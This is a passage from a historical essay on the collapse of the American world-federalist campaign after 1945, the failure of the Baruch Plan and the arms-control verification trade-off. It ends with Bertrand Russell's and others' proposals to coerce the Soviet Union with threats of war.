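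The Chicago committee tried to guard against the danger by dividing power among several bodies, limiting the President to one term, and creating a Tribune of the People to defend minorities against the world government. The runner-up in the election would hold this post, so a majority could not easily fill it with its own candidate. The Council could block the President's choice of judges by a two-thirds vote.

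Even so, the President would have headed the executive, presided over the highest court and chaired the Guardians. Removing a President would have required the agreement of three-quarters of the sixty judges, and the first President would have appointed all sixty. In an emergency, the Council and the judges could have suspended freedom of speech, assembly and travel for six months at a time, as often as they liked. A region would normally have lost its Guardian if the other Guardians expected sedition there, so it would have had no vote on the use of force when force was most likely to be used against it.

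Minimalists hoped to avoid tyranny by giving the world government fewer powers. But it would still have to control the only large army, and a written limit on its other powers would not restrain commanders who chose to ignore it. Any force strong enough to disarm the United States or the Soviet Union would also be strong enough to rule them, and the federalists never fully resolved this difficulty.

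### The modern debate

Most scholars today think that states can avoid nuclear war without giving up their independence, usually through deterrence, arms control or both. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Campbell Craig contrasts this majority with two schools that want to replace the present system of states. One school wants a world state as the sociologist Max Weber defined a state, with a monopoly on legitimate force. Craig has defended that position himself and, according to an interview with him in E-International Relations, believes that only a world state can eliminate the nuclear threat.

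The historical record supports the majority so far. Since the first Soviet test in 1949, rival powers have had atomic bombs for 77 years without using them on each other. Einstein's talk of inevitable war gave his readers little reason to expect this. But if the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. The peace is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would find alarming. At the same annual risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 200 years would be about 87 per cent.

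This supports the federalists' doubts about relying on sovereign states, but the same calculation applies to a world state. A world state with a 1 per cent annual risk of civil war or dictatorship would probably fail within two centuries too. It would need to be safer than deterrence over a very long time, and no government has lasted long enough to show that this is possible.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects both anarchy among sovereign states and a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that nuclear weapons have left states unable to protect their people, as gunpowder and railways once left smaller political units. But he considers force concentrated at the centre a danger of the same kind as anarchy. He proposes that states bind one another through republican institutions, with divided power and strong arms control, so that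 no government, national or global, could use nuclear weapons quickly or alone. One of his models is the early United States, whose member states kept their own militias and were neither fully sovereign nor subject to a powerful central army.

Deudney's approach will appeal more to anyone who fears tyranny, and it does not require a world nation to exist first. It is weakest when a large state decides to rearm. Common institutions able to stop that state would have much of the coercive power that Deudney wants to avoid. If they cannot stop it, its neighbours will keep the means to rearm as well, and a crisis could start a race to rebuild. The American system that Deudney uses as a model lasted about seventy years and ended in civil war.

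Craig's world state could in principle stop such a race, but it would have to deal with rebels who knew how to make a bomb. It would also have to form peacefully among governments that already have thousands of bombs. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, starts by treating humanity as a single group whose survival should come before the security of any one nation. Niebuhr would have asked how many people feel that they belong to such a group, and whether they would still feel it if their own country were ordered to disarm.

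## The federalist campaign and its collapse

American federalists hoped to make world government an issue that could decide elections. By 1949 about a quarter of each house of Congress had sponsored a resolution in favour of a world federation. Neither house ever voted on it, and by 1956 the main federalist organisation had lost almost two-thirds of its members.

### Asheville and Montreux

In February 1947 five groups met at Asheville, North Carolina, and merged into the United World Federalists. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* lists them as Americans United for World Government, World Federalists, the Massachusetts Committee for World Federation, Student Federalists and World Citizens of Georgia. The new organisation's full name ended "for World Government with Limited Powers Adequate to Prevent War", which committed it to the minimalist programme. It planned to organise voters in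 local chapters until representatives faced "an irresistible political force". Its first president, Cord Meyer, was a former marine who had lost an eye on Guam.

World Republic, a group of students and veterans from the Chicago area, had pushed for the merger but stayed out of it. Its members wanted the public to elect a world constitutional convention instead of asking governments to reform the United Nations.

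The United World Federalists grew quickly for two years.

| Date | Members | Chapters or income |
|---|---|---|
| February 1947 | About 18,000, in the founding groups | |
| November 1948 | | 600 chapters |
| 1949 | 45,000 | 720 chapters |
| 1951 | About 40,000 | Income over $180,000 |
| 1956 | About 17,000 | Income about $65,000 |

These are Yoder's figures. Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* puts peak membership at 47,000, and one chapter head later remembered 60,000. Even the highest figure is about one American in 2,500. The average chapter in 1949 had about sixty members.

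Members paid three dollars a year, so dues could have brought in about $135,000 in 1949. In November 1948 Meyer announced a $550,000 expansion programme, which must have relied heavily on donations. The largest gift, $1 million from Anita McCormick Blaine, an heiress to a farm-machinery fortune, went to a separate Foundation for World Government. Other groups kept their distance from the foundation because they expected Henry Wallace, by then running for president against Truman with communist support, to be a trustee. Baratta calls Blaine's gift the only substantial money the movement received, which is hard to reconcile with Meyer's budget.

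In August 1947 federalists from about two dozen countries met at Montreux, Switzerland, for the first congress of the World Movement for World Federal Government. They called for a federation open to every nation. It would have its own armed forces, raise its own taxes, make laws that bound individuals, and own atomic development. By 1950, according to Baratta, the World Movement had 73 member organisations in 22 countries and 151,000 individual members, about two-thirds of them outside the United World Federalists.

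The delegates at Montreux endorsed both reform of the United Nations and an elected convention. Henry Usborne, a British Labour MP, led the campaign for the convention. Supporters planned to elect one delegate for every million people, without waiting for governments to agree. The Tennessee lawyer Fyke Farmer proposed in *Plan for Representation in World Constituent Assembly at Geneva, 1950* that American states lend their ordinary election machinery, while European campaigners organised unofficial ballots. The convention met in Geneva in the winter of 1950–51. The Harvard Crimson (1955) reports that Tennessee sent two delegates, but calls the gathering "embryonic". Even a well-attended convention would have had no power to make a government accept its constitution.

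### State resolutions and referendums

Robert Lee Humber, a North Carolina lawyer, had been lobbying state legislatures for world federation since before the United States entered the war. His own state passed a resolution supporting it in 1941. By 1948, by Yoder's count, he had persuaded sixteen of the forty-eight legislatures to ask the federal government to support the idea. These resolutions were not binding, and some predated the atomic bomb. Maryland passed one in 1943 and another in 1949.

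The United World Federalists then asked the states to back a more specific proposal, an amendment to the US Constitution that would let the country join a world government. Alan Cranston, a journalist who succeeded Meyer as president and later became a senator, helped get a resolution supporting it through the California legislature in 1949. In March 1950 a committee of the Massachusetts Senate held a six-hour hearing on a similar resolution. Six states had passed one by then, according to The Harvard Crimson's *World Federalists Support State Bill*.

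Some of the six, including North Carolina, were also among Humber's sixteen, so adding the two figures would overstate the number of states. Six was also far too few to require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. Under the Constitution, Congress must do so when two-thirds of the states apply, which then meant thirty-two.

The federalists also won referendums. They carried an early one in Massachusetts by about nine to one. In November 1948 Connecticut voters approved their position by 130,548 to 11,467, or 92 per cent. But about 880,000 people in Connecticut voted for president that day, so only about one in six voted on world government. The rest may have been indifferent, missed the question, or not had it on their ballots. The result shows that the federalists could bring out their supporters, but it is poor evidence of what the whole state thought.

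### How much the public supported

Polls give a better idea of general opinion. In 1946 Gallup asked Americans about taking part in replacing national armed forces with an international police force to keep the peace. Yoder reports that 52 per cent were in favour, 24 per cent opposed and 22 per cent undecided. In April 1948 Meyer cited a Roper poll in which 63 per cent wanted the United States to take the first step towards turning the United Nations into a strong federation.

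The eleven-point difference does not prove that support had grown, because Yoder paraphrases both questions and Meyer was an advocate choosing a favourable result. As Yoder describes them, Gallup's question included the elimination of national armies, while Roper's referred to a stronger United Nations, which people may have found easier to accept. Support also depended on which institution was named. Few people wanted to put atomic energy under the Security Council when pollsters asked in October 1945.

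The Gallup result is still impressive, because respondents heard about one very large sacrifice and more than half accepted it. But judging by Yoder's account, nobody asked them whether they would pay taxes to a world government, let its officers arrest Americans, or obey a legislature in which the United States had a minority of the votes. They also answered when the United States was at peace and was the only country with the bomb.

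Politicians' support was just as hard to measure. Of sixty-five candidates for Congress who answered a questionnaire in 1946, fifty-three approved of turning the United Nations into a federation that made laws by majority vote. Hundreds of others ran that year, and candidates who liked the idea were probably more likely to reply.

### The resolution of 1949

The federalists' requests to Congress became more modest over time. In 1948 Representatives Walter Judd of Minnesota and Brooks Hays of Arkansas introduced a resolution asking the president to call a conference to revise the United Nations Charter. House Concurrent Resolution 64, of 1949, called only for Congress to declare that developing the United Nations into a world federation open to all nations should be a fundamental objective of American foreign policy. The federation would have "defined and limited powers adequate to preserve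 peace and prevent aggression", and would make and enforce world law.

A concurrent resolution expresses the opinion of Congress and does not have the force of law. This one contained nothing about disbanding the Army or giving up the American veto, although a federation able to prevent aggression would have required both. It was therefore easy to sponsor. Baratta counts 111 sponsors in the House, including John F. Kennedy, Christian Herter and Jacob Javits. In the Senate, Charles Tobey of New Hampshire and twenty-one colleagues introduced a matching text, Senate Concurrent Resolution 56. That June, eight thousand people attended a rally for the resolution at Madison Square Garden in New York, where Supreme Court Justice William Douglas was the main speaker.

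Dean Acheson, now Secretary of State, had already heard a request for a similar declaration and given it little encouragement. On 12 April 1949, eight days after the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty, he met a delegation from Boston. They brought a statement signed by forty-three people and asked him to name limited world government as an ultimate goal of American policy. They argued that many young professors and students were drawn to Soviet doctrine because the Western democracies offered no programme for overcoming nationalism. According to the State Department's memorandum of the conversation, Acheson promised to consider their views carefully, but said that a limited world government would face the same Soviet obstruction as the United Nations. He added that Cordell Hull, a former Secretary of State, and other supporters of the United Nations believed federalist agitation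 was harming the organisation by drawing attention to its weaknesses.

### The Atlantic alternative

The North Atlantic Treaty, in force by August 1949, gave worried Americans another answer to the Soviet threat. Its members promised to help defend one another, and each kept its own army and government. The treaty did not need Soviet consent.

The North Atlantic Treaty also revived Clarence Streit's plan for a union of democracies. His allies formed the Atlantic Union Committee under Owen Roberts, the retired Supreme Court justice who had dissented at Dublin, New Hampshire. Robert Patterson, who as Secretary of War had backed Stimson's approach to Moscow, now supported an Atlantic federation. The committee's resolution asked the president to invite the democracies that had sponsored the treaty to a convention to explore a federal union. *The Atlantic Union Resolution* shows that its backers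 borrowed the treaty's language about freedom and the rule of law for the preamble.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee heard witnesses on 12 and 13 October 1949 and published their testimony as *To seek development of the United Nations into a world federation* (1950). Cranston spoke for the United World Federalists. Roberts told the committee that he admired the federalists' aims but thought it very unlikely that anyone could strengthen the United Nations over Soviet objections. According to Bodager's *An inquiry into the history, background and progress of the Atlantic Union* (1959), Roberts also argued that a democracy and an autocracy could not federate, because power comes from below in a democracy and from above in an autocracy. Representative James Wadsworth compared a federation of all countries to the Tower of Babel.

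Several members of Congress suggested combining the two resolutions. In December Streit offered to add a clause making a stronger United Nations the ultimate goal, provided that the Atlantic union came first. But the United World Federalists thought that a union without the Soviet Union would divide the world into hostile blocs, and at their first assembly they had explicitly dissociated themselves from anyone who would exclude the Soviets. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (Lent, 1955) observed that federalists who wanted every country to join usually favoured a government with limited powers, while those who would start with a few countries tended to want more. A joint resolution could have left this disagreement open, but the federalists would have had to settle it before writing a constitution.

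The House committee spent 23 January 1950 on the Atlantic proposal and never sent any of the resolutions to the full House.

### The Senate hearings

A Senate subcommittee held nine days of hearings between 2 and 20 February 1950. Bodager counts seven proposals before it, and Time's *World Architects* counts eight. Besides the two main federalist plans, senators heard a proposal from Hamilton Fish Armstrong, editor of *Foreign Affairs*, who wanted the loyal members of the United Nations to work around the Soviet veto. The bridge player Ely Culbertson proposed an international force recruited mainly from small countries. Seventy-seven witnesses testified, and another eighty-one people sent statements. Spokesmen for railway workers, farmers and the Junior Chamber of Commerce supported some form of world or regional government.

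By the time the hearings opened, forty-eight of the ninety-six senators had backed at least one of the proposals to change the world order, but they did not agree on which one. Many had backed two or more, and no proposal had much more than a quarter of the Senate behind it. Estes Kefauver, the main sponsor of the Atlantic resolution, claimed twenty-five supporters for it.

The State Department sent Dean Rusk and John Hickerson. Hickerson asked whether Americans would accept a common citizenship, currency and tax system, and whether they would let their representatives be a minority in a union's parliament. He said that a federation formed at that time, "far from providing additional strength", might weaken its members and divide them. Time presented these as objections to all the plans. According to Bodager, Hickerson was mainly attacking the Atlantic resolution, and he said that the department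 would support it only if it met four conditions:

- it advanced American interests;
- the peoples concerned supported it;
- there was a reasonable chance of agreement;
- it strengthened the North Atlantic community.

He did not think it met any of the conditions, and warned that a failed convention would damage the new alliance. The fear was reasonable, but he was also asking the sponsors to show beforehand that a convention would succeed, when its purpose was to find out. The world federalists would have found the conditions even harder to meet, since their plan needed Stalin's agreement.

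The Foreign Relations Committee reported on 1 September and neither recommended nor rejected any of the resolutions. Members thought that a text nobody objected to would achieve little, and that a strong one might cause disunity. They were also unsure whether an international organisation could reduce the tension between East and West, or whether governments had to reduce it before any such organisation could work. The second possibility was close to Niebuhr's argument that community must come before government. Members also said they had not fully considered the effects of the war in Korea, which had begun in June, four months after the hearings.

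Both world-federation resolutions died in committee, although later campaigners, including Pointer (2019), have written that the House and Senate "debated" them. Bodager thinks the quarrel between the Atlantic and world federalists contributed to their failure. The quarrel certainly gave hesitant senators an excuse, but the administration's opposition probably mattered more, since it applied to both plans.

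### Accusations of disloyalty

Witnesses from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Coalition (which spoke for forty-five patriotic societies) and similar groups also testified at the Senate hearings. They objected to the loss of sovereignty, and some called the United World Federalists subversive. In the same month, Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign against alleged communists in the State Department. In 1950 Joseph Kamp, a prolific anti-communist pamphleteer, published a book against the federalists that named the members of Congress who had supported them.

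The charge of communism was absurd, since Moscow opposed world government and Soviet radio had called Meyer "the fig leaf of American imperialism". Cranston nevertheless felt he had to deny it, and said his organisation barred communists. Truman was more relaxed. When veterans complained that Thomas Finletter, his Secretary of the Air Force, had been a federalist, he replied that such talk gave him "a pain in the neck", though he added that he and his critic had probably both joined organisations they wished they hadn't.

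Local members had more to lose, and the risk of being accused of disloyalty would have discouraged people from joining. In Hagerstown, Maryland, the Junior Chamber of Commerce agreed to co-sponsor a federalist play but withdrew under pressure from the American Legion. After the performance, a Legion official questioned the loyalty of Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and Cranston's successor as president. Cousins answered that his real flag was the American one, and that he had spoken at a communist-front meeting only because the State Department had asked him to present its case. A broadcaster called a Californian teacher a communist because of her membership. She sued and won more than $50,000 in 1953.

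### The states change their minds

State legislatures began to withdraw their resolutions. In 1951 Maryland's legislators considered a measure, reprinted in the Archives of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1951* (1951), to repeal those of 1943 and 1949. They listed the powers they believed a world government would have. They were right about some, including direct taxes and laws enforceable on individuals. But they also wrote that it would take over its members' national debts and gold reserves and regulate their currencies, none of which the United World Federalists had asked for. The maximalists at Chicago did want a world currency, and opponents had little reason to distinguish between the two groups. The legislators added that the federalists' own literature and speeches contradicted their claim to be working through the United Nations.

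Senators in Virginia reconsidered and decided that world government would "entail the surrender of national sovereignty". Giving up some sovereignty had always been the purpose, so they had either not read the earlier resolution closely or supported it as a general wish for peace.

Yoder writes that the legislatures reversed themselves "one by one" but gives no total. Hartford Business Journal's *State House unanimously agrees* reports that Connecticut's House of Representatives voted to rescind the state's call for a convention some seventy years after the legislature made it. A state could also lose interest without repealing its call, so the number of rescissions is a poor measure of the decline.

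### Whether Korea caused the decline

The war in Korea hurt the federalists in two ways. Americans were now fighting a Soviet ally, which made a common government with Moscow seem more remote than ever. The United Nations had also acted against the invasion, because the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Security Council and could not veto its decision. The senators' September report raised the possibility that the Soviet Union might leave for good and that the organisation might then have more vitality. Anyone who agreed had less reason to replace the United Nations with a federation. Federalists could answer that the war proved them right about sovereign states, but this did not bring them new members.

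In Washington, the campaign had failed before the Korean War began. By June 1950 Acheson had answered a request for only a statement of long-term intent with a list of difficulties, the House committee had heard the case and taken no action, and the State Department had testified against the main rival plan. The Soviet bomb test, the Atlantic alliance and the first accusations of disloyalty also preceded the war. Even the resolution's sponsors had committed themselves to very little, and there is no sign that a majority of either house would have voted for it.

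Membership dropped by only about an eighth between 1949 and 1951, and then by more than half in the next five years. The Korean War and the loyalty campaign probably explain much of the decline, though members may also have left because they saw that lobbying Congress had produced nothing.

Yoder puts more of the blame on the leaders. Their 1950 assembly reaffirmed that a federation should be open to all, but the 1951 assembly endorsed a partial one in case the Soviet Union refused to join. In 1952 they accepted the Atlantic Union Committee's offer to cooperate. Meyer had left in 1951 to join the Central Intelligence Agency. Yoder argues that by trying to prove their patriotism they gave up the one idea that distinguished them, and he quotes Cousins's later judgement that the organisation "was strongest when its message was purest". But its message was purest in the years before Korea and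 McCarthy, so the membership figures cannot show whether a bolder message would have kept people from leaving.

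## Explanations of the failure, and whether force could have succeeded

The federalists never negotiated with Moscow, so nobody can know how Stalin would have answered an offer of world government. Governments did negotiate over international control of atomic energy, and historians still disagree about why the talks failed. Some blame Baruch, Stalin or the American government, while others argue that no treaty could have kept both sides safe. Some people at the time wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to force the Soviet Union to accept control.

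### Four explanations

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's changes spoiled an acceptable plan | Soviet willingness to accept international ownership if the veto stayed | Soviet objections to parts of the plan that came from the consultants |
| Stalin would have refused any plan | Orders to build the bomb whatever happened at the United Nations | Signs that he would slow the programme in return for a concession |
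| Washington never meant to give up the bomb | Private admissions that the talks were for show | Serious preparations to hand over plants and bombs |
| No design could have satisfied both sides | Each side's minimum demand was more than the other could safely grant | A scheme that officials on both sides privately thought safe |

Baruch made it easier for Moscow to justify a refusal, but he probably did not cause it. Bechhoefer and Wu criticize his handling of the veto, and Acheson's committee had warned him about penalties before he spoke, but most of what Moscow refused came from the consultants. In July 1946 Gromyko objected to an independent Authority and to limits on sovereignty, and the Soviet plan of 1947 left mines and plants in national hands. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the first detailed attack on the plan in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, was about the stages in which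 it would take effect. *Pravda* objected that the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process, which Acheson's letter of March 1946 had also allowed.

David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), is the historian most closely associated with the view that Stalin was set on having a bomb. The evidence in his Wilson Center essay includes the crash programme of August 1945 and Gromyko's recollection. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, seemed to fear neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race, and saw scientific exchange as a way to obtain American knowledge.

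None of this quite proves that Stalin would have refused every plan. Governments sometimes build weapons and then bargain them away, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their medium-range missiles in 1987. Nobody offered Stalin an immediate halt to American bomb production, so it is unknown whether he would have accepted one. But no known document shows that he considered slowing his programme, and he very probably would have refused any plan that Congress would have approved.

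Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) puts more of the responsibility on Washington, where officials thought the American atomic monopoly would last and gave them diplomatic leverage. Larry Gerber, in "The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War" (1982), treats the plan as part of a wider US effort to shape the post-war order. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control.

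Some American officials did consider giving up part of the country's atomic program. Stimson had proposed to stop making bombs, and the consultants worked out in detail which plants the United States would hand over. But officials wanted different things, and only Soviet acceptance would have shown which of them could win the Senate's approval.

In "The Quest for Security" (1974), Barton Bernstein argued that both governments were responsible because neither would take the risks the other required. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko also stress the situation both governments were in. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the book on how hard it was to design a transition that kept both countries safe when only one had the bomb and trust was falling. A later theory of arms control gives a more exact reason why such a design might not exist.

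### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors who can detect cheating will also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can admit enough inspectors to make any cheating obvious.

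In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. For a deal to last, monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. Leaving out the small cost of the secret effort itself, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses either when its new weapons become known or when inspectors catch it. G is how much better off the cheat is if newly armed than if caught and punished.

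If S is 1, G is 4 and λ is 10 per cent, monitoring must detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If better engineers raise λ to 20 per cent, the minimum becomes three-quarters.

Monitoring must also leave the inspected state reasonably safe, which limits how much inspectors can see. The more they learn, the better their government would do in a war or an arms race, and past some point it would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse to be that open.

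Suppose that each side needs inspections that would detect cheating by the other at least a third of the time. An open country, whose press already reports most of what inspectors would see, might safely allow a detection rate of up to 60 per cent, so any rate between a third and 60 per cent would make a deal possible. A secretive country with military sites next to its atomic plants might be safe only up to 25 per cent, and then no level of monitoring would satisfy both sides. If better engineers raised the required minimum above 60 per cent, even the open country could not make a deal.

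Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. He had reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

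The theory is harder to test than this case suggests, because a historian can easily call the trade-off severe whenever talks fail. In the negotiations for the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet leaders became less worried about inspection partly because they decided their generals had exaggerated the danger, even though their factories were no safer to show. How severe a trade-off looks therefore depends partly on how much each government fears the other.

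### Soviet mines and plants in 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe apply this argument to the Baruch Plan. They find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

The minimum level of monitoring was high because the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have no bombs at all. As Coe and Vaynman point out, a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because the first few change the balance of power most. No satellites existed in 1946 to watch Soviet construction, so nearly all the reassurance would have had to come from people on the ground.

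The Soviet Union could accept little inspection because it kept so much else secret. Inspectors travelling to its mines and plants would have seen how badly the war had damaged its industry and railways. Washington needed a survey of raw materials to trust a treaty, but Moscow had to keep the results from the American air forces. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, poor intelligence made it immensely difficult for American planners to choose targets in the late 1940s, and the survey would have solved much of that problem.

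Gromyko's first draft, which banned only the bombs, would have made the problem worse. Coe and Vaynman explain that a ban on making fissile material is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons. Production plants are large and few, while a small team can assemble bombs at any of dozens of military bases and pass off the work as tests of ordinary explosives. Any serious check on compliance with the Soviet draft would have required sending foreign inspectors into the places Stalin least wanted them to see. The consultants had chosen the better activity to control, but they still needed the survey.

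A neutral monitor could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was keeping the rules. The Authority's international staff might have served as this monitor if both governments had trusted them. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, did not trust them, and wrote in 1946 that any such organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". His suspicion was reasonable, given the voting record of the United Nations and what later happened in Iraq.

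The United States also had secrets to protect. An accurate count of its bombs would have shown Moscow how few there were to back American diplomacy, and a full account of uranium supplies would have exposed Groves's attempt to corner the market.

The trade-off is a good reason to think that no treaty could have abolished the bomb safely with the inspection methods of 1946. But it was severe because the American and Soviet governments each thought the other might attack. Soviet engineers would have worried much less about Canada having a map of their mines. The trade-off therefore cannot be separated from the policies of Stalin and Truman.

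### Whether a different course could have produced agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They cite weak support in both Washington and Moscow, growing tension over Europe and Iran, confused policymaking, and the obstacles to any staged and verifiable scheme. They think clearer and better-informed policy would probably not have secured an agreement, and that any agreement might soon have collapsed.

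Their verdict is persuasive about small changes, such as a more tactful negotiator, but less so about large ones because, as they acknowledge, the causes were connected. Better relations in 1945, for example, would have eased the tension, made inspection less dangerous and won more support for control.

Bohr wanted the Allies to talk to Stalin before either side had a working bomb. The two sides would have been more equal then than they were in 1946, though the United States was already building plants for its bomb. Stalin made his own project a priority only after Hiroshima, which gives Bohr's idea some support.

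But Stalin was probably reacting to what the bomb had done rather than to the Allies' silence, since his spies had told him most of what the Allies had not. American officials had known about the spying since 1943, and some trusted him less because of it. An early approach would have had few drawbacks and might have made the later talks less bitter, but it would not have solved the problem of inspection.

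If the United States had offered the Acheson-Lilienthal Report unchanged, without the veto clause, Moscow would have had to say what it disliked about the Authority, as Bechhoefer's criticism of the clause implies. The Soviet complaints about the survey, the continued production of American bombs and foreign ownership of Soviet plants would all have remained. Moscow would most likely still have refused, but more slowly and with a fuller explanation, from which Washington would at least have learned more about what the Soviets wanted.

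The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. The obvious candidates included Molotov, who followed Stalin's line in the talks, and Beria, who ran the bomb project. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors relaxed some of his foreign policy but kept building atomic weapons. This is only a rough guide to what new leaders would have done in 1945, because by 1953 they had an arsenal to protect and faced a much larger American one. A new leader might have avoided some quarrels, but accepting the plan would still have required him to let foreigners map the country's mines.

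If the United States and the Soviet Union had had similar armies and similar numbers of bombs, they could have given up the same things at the same time, which would have removed the unfairness in the stages of the American plan. But inspectors would then have had to trace two stocks of bomb material, and any bombs that one side hid would have given it a greater advantage once the other had disarmed. Parity makes it easier to agree on a limit than on abolition. The two powers did agree on missile numbers in the 1970s, when they could count each other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors.

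Zaidi and Dafoe also mention that the outcome might have changed if the United States had stopped the Soviet programme by force or the threat of it.

### Bertrand Russell's threat of war

The best-known advocate of compulsion was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. He had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but he believed that some wars were justified, including the one against Hitler. Like the federalists, he believed that only a world government could prevent atomic war, and he saw Stalin's Soviet Union as the main obstacle to such a government.

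In October 1945, eight months before Baruch's speech, Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States lead a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect, he thought war would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". He held that such a war would be justified only if peaceful persuasion had failed, victory was possible without exhausting the victors, and the purpose was a democratic world authority that would make later wars less likely.

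His public statements varied over the next three years, and so did his view of whether Moscow would give in. The table follows Perkins's *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994).

| Date | Occasion | What Russell proposed | Whether Moscow would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Magazine article | A confederation, with war if Moscow refused to join | He did not say |
| November 1945 | House of Lords | Putting the case for control convincingly | Yes, even without a threat |
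| December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | An alliance that would tell Moscow to join or fight | Probably |
| March 1948 | *The New Leader* | A threat of war | No opinion |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist | War, if necessary, to establish world government | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | A stronger Western alliance | He hoped that strength would deter it |

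Russell's talk at Westminster School caused most of the later controversy. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he answered that if Soviet policy remained aggressive, there were three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and preferred an early war to a late one. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, recalled decades afterwards that Russell had called for an American nuclear attack. Zaidi and Dafoe quote this recollection. The printed text of the talk supports a milder reading, since Russell made the comparison conditional on Soviet conduct and had already recommended deterrence.

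### The dispute over what he meant

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz argues that Russell did not. Advocating preventive war means wanting the war, whereas Russell wanted Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy and proposed threatening war to achieve this. Blitz contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow, he wanted to do it today. Moscow could have satisfied Russell by accepting the Baruch Plan, but nothing it did could have satisfied von Neumann.

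Perkins calls Russell's policy a conditional form of preventive war, and thinks it matters morally whether Russell expected the threat to work. Russell mostly did until 1947, but in the letter to Marseille he no longer expected it to, and wrote that war would be worthwhile even though Western Europe "will be lost to civilization for centuries". Perkins later wrote in *Russell and Preventive War* that he essentially agreed with Blitz and did not mind which label people used. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz still questioned whether Russell's estimate of Soviet compliance affected the morality of the policy.

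Douglas Lackey was less forgiving, arguing that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty is hardly different from a plain call for war. Perkins replied that Moscow would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialist system. This fairly describes what Russell said, but Stalin would not have believed that his regime could survive without an army.

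A calculation shows why so many people heard the ultimatum as a call for war. Suppose that an early war would do 5 units of harm and a later atomic war 20, and that a threat would remove the danger of a later war, through either submission or an early war. If there is an even chance of a later war, the expected harm from waiting is 10. The expected harm from the threat is at most 5, even if Moscow is certain to refuse. Someone who shared Russell's belief that a terrible war was likely, and that an early one would be short, would favour the ultimatum whether or not he expected it to succeed.

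The conclusion depends on those two beliefs. If the chance of a later war is only 10 per cent, the expected harm from waiting is 2, and the threat is better only if Moscow is more than 60 per cent likely to yield. If, in addition, the harm from an early war is 15 because the Red Army would overrun Europe, that threshold rises to about 87 per cent. Russell's letter to Marseille suggests that 15 was nearer the truth.

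He also overlooked the possibility that the threat itself would make Moscow less willing to yield. Blitz faults him for not engaging with Kennan, who argued in 1947 that public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to give way without losing prestige. Kennan wanted patient containment and demands that left Moscow a dignified way to comply. Byrnes's experience in London in 1945, when hints about the bomb drew only jokes from Molotov, supports Kennan's argument.

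Russell later gave contradictory accounts of his position. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive atomic war a communist invention. In 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true", and added that he had not wanted a nuclear war but had thought it might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing. Perkins thinks Russell had forgotten the letter to Marseille and was embarrassed when it came out in 1954. Blitz thinks he grew tired of explaining the difference between a threat and an attack.

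Russell's contemporaries did not always see the difference either. Andrew Bone, an editor of his papers, records that in November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's recent statements on preventive war.

### Burnham, Eliot and the generals

In *The Struggle for the World* (1947), the American political writer James Burnham called for subversion to bring down the Soviet state, followed by air strikes on military targets if that failed. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay also favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, as did the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop.

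Perkins goes further and says that the Defense Department itself advocated preventive war from 1946 to 1950, citing secret plans for surprise atomic attacks. Those plans are weak evidence that it did, because armed forces routinely prepare for wars that their governments do not intend to start.

### Why no ultimatum or preventive war followed

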